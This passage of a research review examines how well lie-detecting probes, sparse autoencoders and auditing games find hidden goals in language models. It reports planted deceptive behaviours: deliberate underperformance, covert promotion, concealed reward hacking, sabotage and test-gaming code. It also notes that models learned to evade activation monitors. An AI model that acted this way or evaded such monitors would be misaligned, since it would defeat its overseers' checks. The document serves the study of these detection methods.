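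Across eight models with hidden goals, some of them from Cooney and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. This is a real improvement on the 0.75 in the table above. But asking each model whether it had been truthful, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no", worked about as well without reading its activations (a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

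The probe failed on a model that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have believed it had this goal when they asked, in which case its denial was not a lie. In support, they show that the probe's AUROC rises to 0.93 when the conversation includes an example of the behaviour. This is the kind of new evidence that Cronbach and Meehl wanted from anyone who explains away a failed prediction. Even so, it is hard to refute a detector if researchers can attribute its misses to wrong labels.

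Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to those customers and 2 per cent of its denials to users of the free version. Perhaps the model "believes" it has no such goal when it talks to free users. An investigator who talked only to the free version would have found nothing. A lie detector also doesn't help with a model that openly believes in a harmful aim. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes this gap and reports that its probes detected the lying model 96 to 100 per cent of the time.

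### False alarms again

Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare, as in the example of the ten spies. The probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified statements by AI agents, but it caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at 2 per cent false positives and only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. If 100 runs in 100,000 are deceptive and these rates apply to whole runs, the looser threshold flags 57 deceptive runs and 1,998 honest ones, so about 1 flag in 36 is correct. The stricter threshold flags 19 deceptive runs and 999 honest ones, so its flags are less reliable, with about 1 in 54 correct.

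The same experiment also shows that a probe can score well without access to the deceiving model's activations. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed the transcripts. Whatever the probe detected must therefore have been in the text.

False positive rates also depend on the data designers use to set the threshold. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold using honest behaviour in the test itself, which requires knowing which behaviour was honest. Their 1 per cent false positive rate applies to each step an agent takes, so an honest agent that takes 100 steps would set off one false alarm on average. In the earlier work on preference learning, they trained a detector on one data set and used it on another. When they set it to catch 99 per cent of lies in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it flagged roughly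 half of the honest replies.

### What developers can test and examiners could not

A developer can ask a model the same question many times without the model remembering earlier attempts, which no polygraph examiner can do with a suspect. *Telling FIBS* uses this to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only exam questions that a model answered identically in ten out of ten neutral trials, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. Developers can also train a model to lie and measure how often a probe misses the lie, whereas the agencies that used the polygraph hardly ever found out when it had missed one.

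Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations. Luikham took a "fabrication" direction from instructed lies and subtracted it from the activations of a model that had been making things up. This made 97 per cent of the model's fabricated replies honest, while subtracting random directions did so for 35 per cent. But the directions that controlled lying best came from the last word of the prompt, where a probe could detect almost no sign of spontaneous deception. Successfully steering a model is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads it correctly.

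It is unclear whether probes can detect lies when a model deliberately tries to evade them, as it was for people and the polygraph. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade detection, and they point out that a capable model might recognise a test and lie more clumsily in it than in real use. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to evade activation monitors when they were rewarded for doing so in training.

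Developers could also repeat the mistake that examiners made with confessions. If they investigate only the conversations that a probe flags, they will confirm hits but find none of the misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal some misses, such as a false report about a file that anyone can open. It would not reveal a false denial of a hidden goal, because it reads the same as an honest denial.

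## Sparse autoencoders

A developer who worries that a model has hidden aims may not know which concept to train a probe for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help because they need no labelled examples.

### How the method works

Write x for the activation at one layer. The SAE turns x into a longer list z and then rebuilds the activation from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and multiplying it by x measures how strongly the activation points in that direction, as a linear probe does. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. The positive entries of z are the active latents, and each adds its column of W_dec, scaled by its value, to the reconstruction x̂.

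Training adjusts the two matrices W and the constants b to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ makes the SAE use fewer latents but reconstruct less accurately. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Newer designs limit activity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of z, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent.

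In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, each a vector of 2,304 numbers. In a typical setting, about 160 latents were active at a time. They measured reconstruction accuracy by explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always giving the average activation.

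The reason to expect meaningful latents is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores features as overlapping directions, with more features than dimensions, and that only a few features are present in any one input. If so, adding up the features present in an input might be the way to rebuild its activation from the fewest directions.

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would produce a complete list of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes the ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let developers verify that a model will never lie. Achieving this would require a single correct list of features and a method that finds it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a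 survey of 138 studies, distinguishes this goal from three others: describing latents accurately, identifying computations that the network actually uses, and doing well at a practical task. An SAE can achieve one of these goals and fail at the rest.

### How latents get their labels

73,728 latents are too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a latent was especially active and prompted it for a short description. They then gave another copy of the model the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and prompted it to identify which ones did. The latent's label score is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

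This test is fairly easy because the passages that do not activate the latent are chosen at random. The label "coffee" could score well for a latent that responds to all hot drinks, since few random passages mention tea. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a label as well supported only if it also passes a test using near misses chosen to expose its errors.

Label scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the labelling, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording the description did little harm to a score much like the one above, whose reliability stayed at 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in another. Drawing a different random set of example passages reduced its reliability to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random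 selections would. The average over all latents changed much less, which hid the problem. Comparing whole SAEs by their average scores is safer, but only if the procedure stays fixed, because the choice of texts and examples affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

A high score may also come from the way researchers build the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 latents from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In these tests, a language model sees a passage with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the latent's label. The software had cropped most of the activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the ninth of 17 tokens (words or parts of words). A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838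 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks, and under a different assumption about them the rule scored 0.880, still no worse than the models.

The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, and the labels do carry information. On passages cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated 0.33 with the real activations when it had the right labels and 0.01 when Chen had shuffled them. A label score means little without a null test, and shuffling is an easy one to run.

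### Training the same SAE twice

A random seed sets the numbers from which an SAE starts training. If an SAE finds the network's own features, the seed should not matter, just as the glass of a thermometer should not affect its reading. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the total cosine similarity, which for each pair is 1 if the two directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

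In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the latents were shared, compared with 42 per cent in an SAE with 32,000 latents on a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction (a cosine of 0.10), so someone who had trained only that SAE might never have found the citation latent. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of what the model uses.

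In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. About 52 per cent were stable, appearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, appearing in at most 5 per cent. These SAEs had only 16,384 latents, and the comparison used decoder directions alone, so the results do not contradict the 30 per cent figure for Llama.

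Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing unstable ones. This was true even though they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their labels, against 11 per cent for stable latents.

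Some latents may be unstable because several of a network's features lie in one plane. An SAE can describe points in that plane using many different sets of directions, and which set it finds depends on the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different runs covered much the same region of activation space, as this explanation would predict. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not apply to every unstable latent.

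Some SAE designs agree better from seed to seed than others, just as Regnault's air thermometers agreed better than mercury ones. Gerasimov and colleagues give these results for GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
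| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The old ReLU design does best on Regnault's test, but it reconstructs activations least accurately. The test also assumes the principle of single value, which may not hold here. Two SAEs that use different directions for the same plane may both describe it correctly. Disagreement between SAEs is therefore weaker evidence of error than disagreement between thermometers, but it is still evidence against treating either SAE's features as the ones the network itself uses.

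Researchers can also try to increase agreement between SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the latents that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. Among the latents that stayed active, the share that were shared across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty left most latents inactive, with 1,699 of 16,384 still active in one SAE. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would have learned similar features.

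They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0 per cent of trials with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. However, they left out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because the labelling model gave no valid label for them. If those latents counted as failures, the success rate with the penalty would be 8.0 per cent.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the latents could still receive plausible labels. Even a network that has learned nothing turns different words into different activations, so an SAE may find a latent for a particular word and the labelling model may describe it correctly. Such a label describes the text accurately without identifying anything the network has learned.

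Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this null test on GPT-2 and also measured stability. Labels for the random network could score highly, but most of its latents did not reappear with a new seed, while a large group of the trained network's latents did. Agreement between seeds therefore passed a null test that label scores failed, which makes it better evidence, at least for GPT-2, that an SAE has picked up something the network learned.

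Korznikov and colleagues kept the network as it was and made part of the SAE random. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, which largely fixes in advance what each latent responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Everything learns, but the program pulls a decoder direction back whenever its cosine with its random start falls below 0.8.

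If the usual scores reflect features that an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should easily beat all three baselines. The headline results were close. A baseline scored 0.87 against 0.90 for a trained SAE on labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing means predicting a concept, such as whether a review is positive, from a single latent. In the editing test, a researcher replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

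The three baselines did not do equally well, however, as the explained variance and editing scores show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder, the least random of the three, comes close on both labels and editing. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a latent usually starts with a cosine near 0 with any given feature. Turning 37 degrees towards the feature raises that to about 0.6, so the decoder can still learn a lot. The result does show that an SAE can score well on labels and editing even if its latents point only roughly along the network's features, so good scores cannot establish that the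 directions are right.

The fully frozen baselines show which scores depend on learning. Scores for explained variance and editing both fell clearly. Labels also got worse when the encoder was frozen, with only about 30 per cent of latents scoring above 0.7. But in one setting, an SAE with random decoder directions matched the trained SAE's probing score of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance, and the probing test selects the best one.

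Each of these baselines keeps some learned parts and takes its input from a trained network, so none of them removes everything that training contributed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### Testing the benchmark

Most of these scores come from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. As one check on the tests' reliability, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Chanin used the spread of the results to calculate how much two single scores must differ before chance is an unlikely explanation.

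| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Bias removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted damage, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The SAE came from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B that Korznikov and colleagues used in their main experiments. By these figures, the 0.03 gap they found in probing is too small for a single run to establish, but the 0.03 gap in label scores is probably real.

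The last two tests in the table remove latents. For bias removal, a researcher trains a probe on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, then removes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. For targeted damage, the researcher removes the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and checks that probes for other professions still work. Chanin followed four SAEs through training and found that both scores fell when the tests removed 500 latents, as though training made an SAE worse. Bias removal also fell for two of the four at its usual setting of ten latents.

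Developers more often need to choose between similar SAEs, and the benchmark did poorly at this. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant came out best in each of the three repetitions.

To test whether the scores match the ground truth, Chanin used artificial activations from SynthSAEBench. This program builds each activation by adding up directions from a list of 16,384 known features. Some features are common and others rare, and many belong to trees in which a feature can appear only if its parent does. An SAE trains on the sums without access to the list, and a researcher can then compare its latents with the true directions. Chanin trained 35 SAEs and built a perfect one from the true directions.

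Probing performed best. For features the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was between 0.48 and 0.87. It was worse at distinguishing strong SAEs from one another. On simple questions about one feature, using 16 latents, nearly all of them scored above 0.99, although their average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Targeted damage had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. Bias removal ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents removed its correlation with the truth was −0.64. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both of these tests. The label and editing tests need real text and a real language model, so artificial activations cannot validate them.

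Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to test whether good reconstruction implies correct features. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, from about 20 of 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. JumpReLU was among the three that did badly, although it was more consistent across seeds than TopK on GPT-2. The two experiments used different data, but together they suggest that a design that is more consistent across seeds may be less accurate.

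Benchmark scores can also stay about the same while the latents change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was slightly worse and probing was about as good. But for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did at 50 million.

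### Steering as evidence

Steering tests whether a latent's direction affects what the model does, which label scores do not measure. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found a latent labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" that activated on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. Amplifying the latent changed the drink to coffee, so the basic effect does not depend on Anthropic's own model.

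Another latent, labelled "references to coffee", responded more generally to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". This steering test showed that the label was wrong, but a test that used only sentences about drinks would have seemed to confirm it.

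Ronge and colleagues also found that steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. They chose their examples by hand, so they cannot say how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety.

Researchers usually choose which latents to steer by finding ones whose activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that this can mislead. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Removing a single latent can produce an activation that no ordinary text would, and correlations in ordinary text do not determine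 how the model will respond to it.

Because researchers have full access to the network, they can calculate its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. They can then predict the effect of a planned change to the activation by multiplying the change by the gradient. In tests on four pairs of models and SAEs, these predictions got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where removing a latent had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from correlations.

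A steering effect can match the prediction and still give a false picture of how the network normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, due to Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction has two parts. One part follows a concept but has no influence on the output, and the other influences the output but is normally inactive. Pushing along the combined direction changes the answer by a route the network did not use before. Conversely, removing a latent that the network uses may change nothing if the network has a backup route.

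If researchers replace x with an edited reconstruction, the output also changes because the reconstruction is imperfect. They can prevent this by adding only the intended change, W_dec(z′ − z), to the original activation, where z′ is the edited list of latents.

### Simpler tools and the case for discovery

The encoder calculates z from x, so z cannot contain information that x lacks. An SAE can improve a classifier only by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from. Chanin cites experiments by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary probes on activations. This was true even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong, which is when a ready-made list of features ought to help most. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a safety-related task and announced in 2025 that it was giving SAE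 research lower priority.

Some studies found that SAEs did better, but the result depends on the method they are compared with. Jack Gallifant and colleagues compared SAE classifiers with probes that read only the last token of a text. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that in Kantamneni's experiments, much of the SAEs' apparent advantage disappeared once the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

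Steering shows a similar pattern. In one test, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method using SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods worked at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In another comparison, AxBench, SAE steering did worse than prompting the model. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes that result.

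Defenders of SAEs also argue that such contests are the wrong test, because they start from a concept that someone has already named. An SAE can reveal a latent that nobody thought to look for. An investigator can then test the latent on newly written texts, or collect examples and train a probe, so a wrong label wastes time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion. For this purpose, it matters less that an SAE's latents depend on the seed, since a second SAE provides more leads.

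Lamsiyah and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their October 2026 survey. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known concept, and with directions taken straight from a model's activations to control its output. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers can reuse its latents for discovery or to compare many questions, or when it has proved more precise than the alternatives or needed fewer resources.

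The argument from discovery does not help show that a model lacks a feature. If an SAE has no latent for deception, a different seed might have produced one, or deception might be a rare feature of the kind that most designs missed in the artificial data.

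## Testing interpretability methods on planted answers

Researchers can check whether an SAE has missed a feature only in a system whose workings they already know. They can use a system that engineers designed, or build a network and plant the features themselves.

### A computer chip studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and a few registers, which are small stores for numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

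Jonas and Kording used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in a chip. They had the simulated chip start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours, and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type, wired in different ways |
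| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs, such as adding, in any program |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the screen | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
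| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
| Compress all the activity into six components | Some components follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip computes |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. In some of the remaining cases, it stopped only one game. A careless investigator might conclude that a transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong was specific to that game. The game does need that transistor to start, but the transistor is not specific to it. Ablation in a neural network can lead to the same mistake, because a component can be necessary for refusing a request without being specific to refusal.

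Some other findings were also true. For example, Granger causality correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator. But none of the methods revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing, or how transistors combine into gates and gates into adders. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not have helped.

Jonas and Kording describe their study of a simulated microprocessor as a test of naive use, and its conditions were fairly unfavorable to the methods. Nobody could play the games in the simulation, and removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid that problem because they can freely choose the networks' inputs. The study also didn't score the methods, so it cannot show which came closest to the right answer.

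### Known features in a toy network

A very small network makes scoring possible. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained one to squeeze a list x of 32 numbers into 8 and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the 32 numbers is a feature, and each is zero 95 per cent of the time. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i, so nobody has to infer it. The trained network stored 22 features and dropped the 10 that mattered least to its training score. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on h.

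Bal compared latents with known directions, as SynthSAEBench does, but added an intervention. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its direction and some latent's decoder direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90. Bal then switched on only that feature in 500 inputs, checked whether the latent became active, and measured how much the output changed when the latent was removed. In a separate test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent.

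| | SAE with 4 active latents | SAE with 13 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never responds to the feature | 2 | 3 |

The two failures in the better SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, almost perfect matches by the usual measure. The network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single latent for that line. An SAE's encoder sets negative values to zero, so the latent was active whenever feature 1 was present but never active when feature 8 was present. The other failures in the table have the same cause.

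Removing that latent had no effect on feature 8. But when Bal forced the latent to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, the output for feature 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other features. So a developer could use this latent to steer feature 8 but would never detect feature 8 by monitoring the latent.

These five failures are real, but a scoring rule that kept the sign of the cosine would have rejected them all without an intervention. Bal's abstract also reports, more alarmingly, that up to 77 per cent of recovered features were inert in the poorer SAE. That figure comes from an earlier run and counts 17 of all 22 pairs, whether or not they passed the 0.90 bar. Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, and the poorer SAE in that run recovered only about 11 per cent of the features.

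Bal also tried the test on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from eight sentences about the concept and eight that were not, so the test used a lower threshold of 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never responded. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and a poor estimate of the direction could have caused the one case.

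### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers can know a network's features without knowing how the network uses them. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. A program called Tracr can turn simple code into a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so researchers know the transformer's circuit exactly. But most of the numbers in such a network are zero, unlike in a trained network.

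Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted known circuits in networks that look more natural. They trained theirs as follows:

1. Assign each step of a program to a component of a new network.
2. Run the program on one input, but replace the result of one step with the result it would have for another input. Make the same swap in the network.
3. Adjust the network until its output changes just as the program's does.
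4. Swap the activations of components that have no assigned step, and adjust the network until these swaps leave the output unchanged.

Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 by first multiplying and then adding. For x = 1 it gives 5. If the product is replaced with 12, the product for x = 4, the program gives 14, and the network has to do the same. Step 4 is new. Networks trained without it gave the right answers and passed the swaps in step 3, but components outside the intended circuit still affected their output, so the networks had learned something other than the planted answer.

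InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found the two about equally good, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may have been wrong or incomplete.

The ranking may partly reflect how the circuits were planted. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. A method could do badly on these networks and still work on an ordinary one. But small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

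Gupta and colleagues note that their planted circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced a component's activation with its average, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they replaced it with zero, some components outside the circuit mattered as well. They also note, however, that zeroing is widely thought unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues checked realism by comparing their networks with ordinary ones trained on the same tasks. The numbers inside had similar distributions. They also removed the parts that ACDC rejected, and their networks resembled the ordinary ones more closely than Tracr's did in how this affected accuracy. This second check uses one of the methods under test, so it would miss any difference that ACDC cannot detect. Each network is also tiny and performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because the networks had too few features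 to find.

### Auditing games

With a full-sized language model, nobody can specify the whole computation, but researchers can train in a behaviour and have someone look for it. In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a known fault and other people try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Four teams investigated a model that, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, had learned to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. (Reward models score a language model's answers during training.)

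*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. SAEs were one of several techniques used in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which latents were active. The game showed that people can find a hidden objective without knowing anything about it in advance. But it involved only one model, and if the teams are treated as a random sample, three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

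A larger sample is hard to get with human auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer, that they differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An AI auditor can play the same game repeatedly because it starts afresh each time.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic applies before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models, three trained to sabotage the company and two harmless. Together they identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either harmless model. Including the harmless models made this a null test as well as a search for planted answers. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, so the result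 does not extend to models that do.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another flatters users, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

For each behaviour, half of the models learned it from example conversations, and half from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves that way. Many disclosed the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. One version showed them only good replies, and a stricter version also penalised disclosures.

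The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every target 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues many varied texts outside the chat format | 58.0% |
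| Target writes the user's messages in many varied chats | 53.2% |
| Target continues replies that begin with chosen words, in many varied chats | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools needs access to the model's activations. Among those that do, the most useful were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering with a direction taken from confessions. SAEs gave little benefit overall. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points.

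The hardest targets had learned from conversations and had the stricter training. On these targets, nine of the twelve tools made the investigator less successful, and none improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points. A benchmark limited to the easiest group would have made interpretability methods look much better.

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator, partly by having a classifier judge whether their outputs were strong evidence for the hidden behaviour. Some tools scored well on this and still did not help, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They suggest three reasons:

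- **The investigator hardly used the tool.** It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where it could. The version that generated many prompts automatically reliably revealed certain behaviours, but with the manual version the investigator found them only about 15 per cent of the time.
- **The tool was distracting.** Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.
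- **The evidence did not suggest the right idea.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. An SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator went on asking general questions about coding.

The last reason matters for how researchers score interpretability methods. The classifier knew the hidden behaviour, so it could easily see why a latent about programming contests was relevant, whereas an investigator has to think of the behaviour first. However, AuditBench measures how well one fairly small model uses each tool, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. In one group of models, SAEs did help the investigator detect opposition to AI regulation, in 8 of 16 runs compared with 1 of 16 without them.

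Every model in AuditBench has a planted behavior to find, and the investigator gets ten guesses. So the success rates don't show how often a tool would lead someone to report a problem in a harmless model.

### How planting changes the result

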